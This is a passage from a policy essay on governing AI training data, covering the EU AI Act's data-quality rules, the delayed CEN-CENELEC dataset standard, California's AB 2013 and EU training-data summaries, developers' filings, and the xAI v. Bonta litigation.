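The scope of the dataset standard, provisionally numbered prEN 18284, includes metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. This is more ambitious than Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259, which leaves the metrics open. A June 2025 outline by the working group's convenor, Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, has separate chapters on raw data and annotations, both of which cover bias and poisoning (deliberately corrupting data so that a model misbehaves). Later chapters cover releasing, maintaining and retiring datasets, and keeping test data independent of training data in meaning. That independence requirement might have caught the problem of the man whose 300 abusive comments appeared in both the training and test data.

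Work on the standard began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. In August 2026 the page still listed only a planned document number. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They have since published the quality management standard. But the draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, so at least part of the programme will miss the target.

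Outsiders have trouble following the work. One complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the public can't see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent. She has a strong case, because if the committee decides how many speakers of a minority dialect make a dataset "sufficiently representative", it will in practice settle much of what the law means for them, and they may never learn who sat on the committee.

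### Can anyone test "sufficiently representative"?

The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Probably no large dataset could have passed. Even in ImageNet, which researchers had used for years, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the validation images had wrong labels. The final law added "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". (The Commission's own summary of Article 10 leaves out both qualifications, but the summary isn't legally binding.)

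The softer wording is open to the opposite complaint, that nobody can fail. Suppose the platform re-checks a sample, concludes that up to 395 of its 20,000 labels may be wrong, and stops there, although it could have paid for another round of checking and found half of them. Article 10 contains no error rate and no rule about how much a company has to spend, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the platform removed errors "to the best extent possible", and a developer can't know in advance which view its inspector will take.

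Safety law has long relied on broad wording like that in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and courts decide what that means by weighing the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. European product law commonly puts broad requirements in legislation and leaves the technical details to standards, which experts can revise as they learn more. A fixed error rate in Article 10 would have been a mistake, because a rate of 2% might be fine for a tool that recommends training courses but far too high for one that helps to diagnose cancer.

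Several of the clauses are also easy to check. An inspector can tell without a threshold whether the platform looked for bias, wrote down its assumptions, and considered Spanish-speaking applicants.

The comparison with older safety law is convincing about vague wording in general, but less so about data at present. A factory inspector can compare machine guards with detailed standards and with those in thousands of other factories. For datasets, the European standard is unfinished, and much of the knowledge it would need doesn't exist yet. No handbook gives the number of comments a team needs from each dialect. Davenport himself asked how to standardise the phrases "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled" in the rules on sensitive data, and said he would welcome help.

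Until the standard is ready, the platform can make its compliance with the law testable by setting its own limits in advance and defending them. For example, it might require that the model's rate of wrongly flagging harmless comments by people who mix English and Spanish be at most half a percentage point higher than its rate for other harmless comments. An inspector could then measure the difference and ask why half a point was acceptable. The duty to explain design choices and assumptions already encourages developers to set and defend such limits, though they will be tempted to choose limits they know they can meet.

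Meeting a numerical limit would not show that the data suit the purpose. The platform could correct every label, add every missing dialect and still have no evidence that an old comment predicts how somebody behaves at work. Article 10 requires the platform to state that assumption and to assess whether its data are suitable. An inspector who enforces those two clauses could object to the hiring tool before anyone counts the wrong labels.

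## Public disclosure of training data, and accountability

The technical documentation for a high-risk system goes to the authorities. California's AB 2013 and Article 53 of the AI Act require developers to publish some information about their training data. Neither covers the platform's moderation queue, because AB 2013 applies to generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other material, and Article 53 applies to general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

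Suppose the platform builds a tool that suggests politer wording when users are about to post abuse. An engineer fine-tunes a language model for it on the labelled comments, but mistakenly uses version 1.1, in which 310 comments are labelled "abusive" only because victims quoted insults in them. Soon afterwards a user types, "She called me vermin. Can a moderator step in?" The tool suggests, "She was a bit unfriendly. Can a moderator step in?" The user wants to know why, and finds one accurate sentence on the platform's website: "We trained this tool on content from our users, some of which people had reviewed."

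Accountability means that the people who made a decision must explain what they did and why to a forum that can question their account and impose consequences if the answers are bad. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a customer with a contract.

The sentence on the website identifies the actor, but it is hardly an account, because it mentions no decision and gives no reason for one. The user isn't a forum either, since nobody at the platform has to reply if he asks about quoted insults. If the platform ignores him, it loses at most one user. Three of the four parts of accountability are missing, yet a summary not much longer than the sentence on the website might meet a legal duty to disclose.

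### California's twelve topics

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their own website. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022. The California Legislature's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* defines training to include fine-tuning, so a platform that fine-tunes another developer's language model can't leave the disclosure to that developer.

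*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, lists the twelve topics that a summary must cover. The platform could truthfully address them as follows.

| Topic | The platform's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | "Our users" |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | "They help the tool recognise abuse" |
| Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | "10,000 to 100,000" |
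| Types of data points, including labels | "Comments labelled abusive or not abusive" |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | "May include copyrighted material" |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | "Licensed, under our terms of use" |
| Personal information | "Yes, in some comments" |
| Aggregate consumer information | "No" |
| Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | "We filtered the comments to improve quality" |
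| When the data were collected | "Since January 2025, and continuing" |
| When the developer first used them | "June 2025" |
| Synthetic data | "None" |

The answer about cleaning comes closest to the user's problem, and it leaves out the guidelines, the majority vote and the 310 wrong labels.

It is unsettled whether such answers are detailed enough. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* raises the question of whether a phrase like "a large corpus of internet text" would be enough. Another law firm, ECJ, says that summarizing all of a developer's datasets together is arguably contrary to the law's purpose, because readers couldn't tell who supplied which data. But it notes that legislators deliberately replaced a stricter standard, a "description of each dataset", with the present wording.

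*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how California's bill on disclosing training data was narrowed. A legislative committee first backed the bill so that Californians could find out what data an AI product had learned from before buying it. The California Labor Federation later supported it so that workers would know about the data behind systems that might judge their performance or job applications. Opponents objected that the terms were vague and that disclosure would help competitors. At successive stages, the legislature limited the bill to generative AI, allowed dataset sizes to be given as ranges, and required only a high-level summary. These changes made the law vaguer, which probably suited the opponents even though they had complained of vagueness.

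AB 2013 doesn't specify who enforces it or what the penalty is. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money. Shen and colleagues point out that a novelist would have to show harm from the missing disclosure itself, which is harder than showing harm from the copying. The state's justice department has at least asked for money to monitor compliance, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

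### The European form

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Unlike California, the European Union supplied a template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a consultation drew over 430 responses, and the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, presents the template as a "common minimal baseline".

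Much of the EU AI Act's training-data summary consists of boxes to tick. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* explains that developers report the amount of text by choosing between under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Other boxes cover public datasets, licensed data, other private data, pages the developer crawled itself, user data and synthetic data. The most revealing entry lists the top 10% of the domain names the developer scraped, ranked by volume of content.

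The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to act on a missing or inadequate summary, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office can therefore hold developers to account, but under this duty it judges only the summary, so a developer that fully and accurately describes a very poor dataset has complied.

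### What developers have filed

The first California filings are longer than the platform's twelve answers but hardly more specific. OpenAI posted a short text that touches on every topic, while Anthropic numbered its answers and explained each one. Goodwin's comparison found that Anthropic disclosed its use of a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI didn't specify how it collected public data. It also found that neither company named a specific dataset. Both said their data may contain personal information. OpenAI said it takes steps to reduce the amount. Anthropic said such information is "incidentally" present in web pages and mentioned tools for obscuring sensitive data.

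Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative services, from Ads to YouTube. It acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is suing to block the law but also posted a disclosure, which lists broad categories such as public internet data. Shen and colleagues judge Anthropic's filing the most detailed of the three they examined, but conclude that none contains enough information to change how anyone handles training data.

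In Europe, the large developers at first didn't use the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprinted everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3, which was a short passage for each model. GPT-5's was a single sentence that divided the data into public information, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. All three companies had signed a code of practice promising the full summary.

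Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded the five training data summaries they had found by March 2026, none from a leading developer. Four passed, including Swiss AI's summary for its Apertus model, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. The researchers used their own framework, so the grades don't settle what the AI Office would accept. But they do show that small teams can fill in the form, which makes it hard for rich companies to argue that it is too much work.

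Shortly before enforcement began, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, now including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The prospect of fines probably helped prompt the new filings. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but Blankvoort and colleagues still found no Google summary in March, so the model's release can't have prompted the filing.

Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were absent from Maynard's list. Maynard attributes most of the gaps to the later deadline for older models. That explanation doesn't fit Mistral, whose 3-series came out in December 2025, four months after the duty began.

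The forms that did appear allow some comparisons. OpenAI and Meta ticked the box for user data, while the developers of Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 reported using none. Dataset sizes are almost impossible to compare, because the middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range and SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same top band for text as GPT-5.5. A developer that licensed one archive ticks the same box as one that licensed a thousand. Nobody outside the companies audits the answers. There is also no central register, so Maynard found some of the forms by working backwards from model pages and once had to extract one from an application's source code.

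Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose, whether or not a law requires it. Its first edition, in 2023, had ten indicators about data, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its data and how it selected that data. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), the December 2025 edition found that training data, particularly how developers acquire it, was still among the most opaque parts of AI systems. Several of the index's creators also co-wrote Shen's newer paper, which faults the index for ranking companies without making clear what each disclosure is meant to achieve.

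### What an outsider would need to see

Shen and colleagues group the problems with disclosure laws into three gaps. One, the specification gap, is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires developers to disclose. They set out levels of transparency to measure this gap, which are applied here to the platform's politeness tool.

| Level | What outsiders get | For the politeness tool |
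|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the contents and processing | "20,000 comments, filtered for English" |
| 1b. Supply chain information | Who collected and labelled the data, with what consent, licences and pay | The contractor's name and what its annotators earned |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no when they ask about a particular item | A user pastes in his old comment and learns whether it is there |
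| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | 1,000 comments with their labels |
| 2c. Full access | All the data | All 20,000 comments |

They then match each goal to the level it requires. A person who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only level 1a. One who wants to know whether her own data were included needs membership access, as does a photographer looking for her pictures. No current law of this kind provides that access. AB 2013 and Article 53 both stay at level 1, although protecting copyright is one of the main reasons people give for them.

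Checking whether data are representative requires at least a large random sample. Suppose the platform reports that 5% of its comments mix English and Spanish. An inspector draws 1,000 comments at random, expects about 50 mixed ones, and finds 20. If the report were true, far fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would have a count that low. The test works only if the inspector draws the sample, because a platform that picks its own 1,000 comments can easily include 50 mixed ones.

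Even full access to the training data wouldn't show whether the tool treats people fairly. Shen and colleagues argue that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because engineers can give extra weight to rare examples during training. Anyone worried about how the tool treats bilingual users should also ask for tests of the tool itself.

Annotators benefit least from these disclosure rules. Their pay belongs to level 1b, which is easy to disclose, but California's twelve topics and the European form both omit it.

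### Food labels

Advocates of data disclosure often compare it to the nutrition panel on food packets. Shen and colleagues studied how well those panels work in the United States and found them a poor model to copy because of what they call the enforcement gap, the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks.

Two federal agencies police food labels under half a dozen laws. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue, so competitors do some of the policing, and they have their own interests. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink while regulators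 were investigating POM's own health claims.

Disclosures about training data are, if anything, harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without the maker's help, but nobody can work out from a finished model how many documents it learned from, whether their authors consented or what the annotators earned. A model may have memorised a text and never reproduce it, and work cited by Shen and colleagues found that models can also complete, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. Few regulators have many AI experts, whereas the agencies that gave up on food labels employed many food scientists.

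Honest disclosure can also be expensive. A developer that admits to using pirated books invites a lawsuit, and Anthropic's settlement over such books cost it $1.5 billion. The penalty for disclosing too little is $2,500 per violation, which would probably add up to much less even if a court counted a great many violations.

Accurate disclosures don't close the impact gap unless readers can understand them and choose something else. American home loans involve about 50 disclosure forms, which confuse borrowers more than they protect them. If every good model has learned from roughly the whole public web, people who object to that have no good alternative.

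For disclosure rules to work, companies also have to respond as intended. After American rules made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Developers seem to have responded to copyright disclosure in a similar way, by saying their data "may include" copyrighted work. That wording protects them whatever the data contain, but authors can't learn from it whether their work was used.

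Shen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should write disclosures for go-betweens such as journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can turn them into something ordinary people can use. This seems right, and go-betweens have already begun to play this role, since researchers rather than consumers noticed which summaries were missing.

### Contents without reasons

Orr, who earlier interviewed dataset creators with Kate Crawford, thinks that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would do little to explain why someone included them or how anyone could object. He gives the example of web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run them, and nobody outside knows how the companies choose which pages to fetch first or how the crawlers find new ones. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions.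 A list of the websites collected would show the imbalance but not the rule someone would have to change to correct it.

He also objects to how people write documentation. They make decisions piecemeal and under pressure, then describe them as an orderly procedure, so readers never learn there was a choice to dispute. The comments team, for example, would probably write that it "selected comments using a lexicon of abusive terms", which is accurate but doesn't reveal that an engineer made up a list of swear words.

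Orr is right that accountability needs reasons, since an account without them leaves a forum little to question. But a law that required developers to publish their reasons would mostly produce flattering ones written by lawyers. An entry that an engineer wrote on the day of the decision is better evidence, but companies won't publish many of those. Lists of contents are also useful without reasons. Thiel could find images of child abuse among LAION's links without knowing why LAION had chosen them.

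In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) cite that discovery in defence of AB 2013, which they compare to an ingredient label. The discovery is a better argument for open datasets than for the law, because a high-level summary would have described LAION-5B as captioned images from the public web, and nobody would have found anything from that description.

### The developers' case

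Developers have three serious complaints about disclosure. The first is that it could reveal trade secrets. Much of the difference in quality between models comes from how their data was chosen and mixed, and companies spend heavily on experiments to get this right. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

Open Future replies that there is little to hide, because all the major developers start from essentially the same public material. On that theory, companies avoid the form because their lists would show how similar their data is. This is plausible for the first stage of training but much less so for later stages, where developers buy specialist examples and design synthetic data. A rival could learn something from knowing that a company had commissioned 50,000 worked tax returns. A sensible rule would require developers to name their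 web sources but let them describe other data in broader categories.

The second complaint is that disclosure gives evidence to people suing developers. A developer that broke the law can expect little sympathy, but much of the law is unsettled, and a company that acted lawfully may still spend years and a great deal of money proving it. AB 2013 makes this worse by covering models released since 2022, including those from before anyone had to plan for publication. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks covering these earlier models could also strengthen xAI's claim that the state is taking its property, because courts ask whether a company could reasonably have expected its secrets to stay secret.

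The third complaint is that the state may not force a company to speak, and the courts have spent most of their time on it.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to suspend enforcement against it while the case went on.

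On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, quotes his reasoning at length. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing between products. American courts let governments regulate such speech more freely than political speech, but California still has to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. On vagueness, he noted that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list, and that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He found that the trade-secret claim lacked specifics and relied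 on "generalizations and hypotheticals", a phrase that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes from the order.

Bernal's ruling was cautious. It saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds, and left room for evidence that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. Critics of weak disclosure have unintentionally helped xAI make that case. If Shen and colleagues are right that the filings are too vague to act on, xAI can question whether they advance a substantial interest.

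California's lawyers defend AB 2013 by stressing how little it requires. Sokhansanj observes that the bland filings from OpenAI and Anthropic make it harder for xAI to claim that compliance would expose valuable secrets. Requiring little makes the law easier to defend in court, but the public also learns less from it. If California wins by arguing that general descriptions are enough, it will struggle to demand specifics later.

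xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. It has a recent precedent to point to. In 2024 the same court blocked a Californian law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies in categories chosen by the state, because it considered those reports noncommercial speech, as LawAI recounts. Bonta calls the training-data summaries "classic commercial speech". They do seem closer to a product description, since the date when a company collected its data is a matter of fact, while a policy on hateful posts involves taking a position.

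The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting California, which argues that a relaxed test should apply to any law that adds accurate information about a product. Whitmer and Rashkovich, whose organisation filed another such brief with eighteen groups in support, warn that a victory for xAI would provide a plan for attacking every state AI transparency law, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

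The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the statute leaves its list of topics open-ended. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and its decision will concern only the temporary order. The constitutional claims remain in the lower court, where Bernal has paused the case. In the meantime, developers have to keep posting summaries.

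### Who else could look

Confidential access for regulators avoids much of the dispute over secrets and speech, because the developer shows its data and records to officials who may not publish them. SB 53 already works partly this way for other safety information. It lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the government's public reports. Officials can ask follow-up questions and impose penalties, so they make a proper forum for accountability. But they need staff who can search billions of documents, and the public has to trust that they looked, and the history of food labels gives little reason for confidence in either.

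Courts can also grant access to training data in individual cases. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an American court allowed data owners to inspect the company's training data for unauthorised use of their content. But an inspector who searches for exact strings will miss content that has been paraphrased, translated or mistyped.

Membership queries would let people check whether the training data includes their own material. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok learned from her drawings now gets, at best, the name of a source and a range of dates to check. With a query service, she could upload a drawing and get a yes or a no. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a match. If the user who reported an insult pastes in his whole comment, an exact search will miss a copy from which an engineer removed a name, while a loose search for "can a moderator step in" will return thousands of other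 people's comments. A dishonest developer could also falsely answer no. Creators can test for this by putting an invented sentence on their pages and searching for it later, although a no might also mean that a filter had removed the page.

Independent auditors could check the developer's answers and publish their findings without publishing the data. They could re-label a random sample of the platform's comments, test the query service against the files, and compare the public summary with both. Cryptographic commitments could help show that the files the auditors saw were the ones used in training. But an auditor whom the platform chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a bad report matters only if a regulator or a customer acts on it. The law would have to specify who appoints the auditor and what happens after a failed audit.

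Fully open datasets let anyone do all of this without asking permission. Ettinger and colleagues released the training data for Olmo 3, so full release is practical for a serious language model. It is easiest for developers who rely on material that was already public. The three open developers on Maynard's list used no data from users and bought no commercial licences. A company that has done either usually can't publish its training data without breaking a promise to its users or licensors. The platform, for example, shouldn't publish 20,000 people's comments to prove that it handled them carefully.

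For the politeness tool, a membership search would confirm that the user's old comments were in the data, and an auditor's sample of 150 labels would probably include two or three of the 310 mistakes. Neither would show why the tool had learned from labels that the team had already corrected. A regulator with access to the audit trail could quickly find the reason in two entries: the July entry that created version 1.2, and a later one showing that an engineer had trained the tool on version 1.1. The regulator could then ask the engineer's manager why nobody had checked which version was used, and order the platform to withdraw the tool until that check was done.
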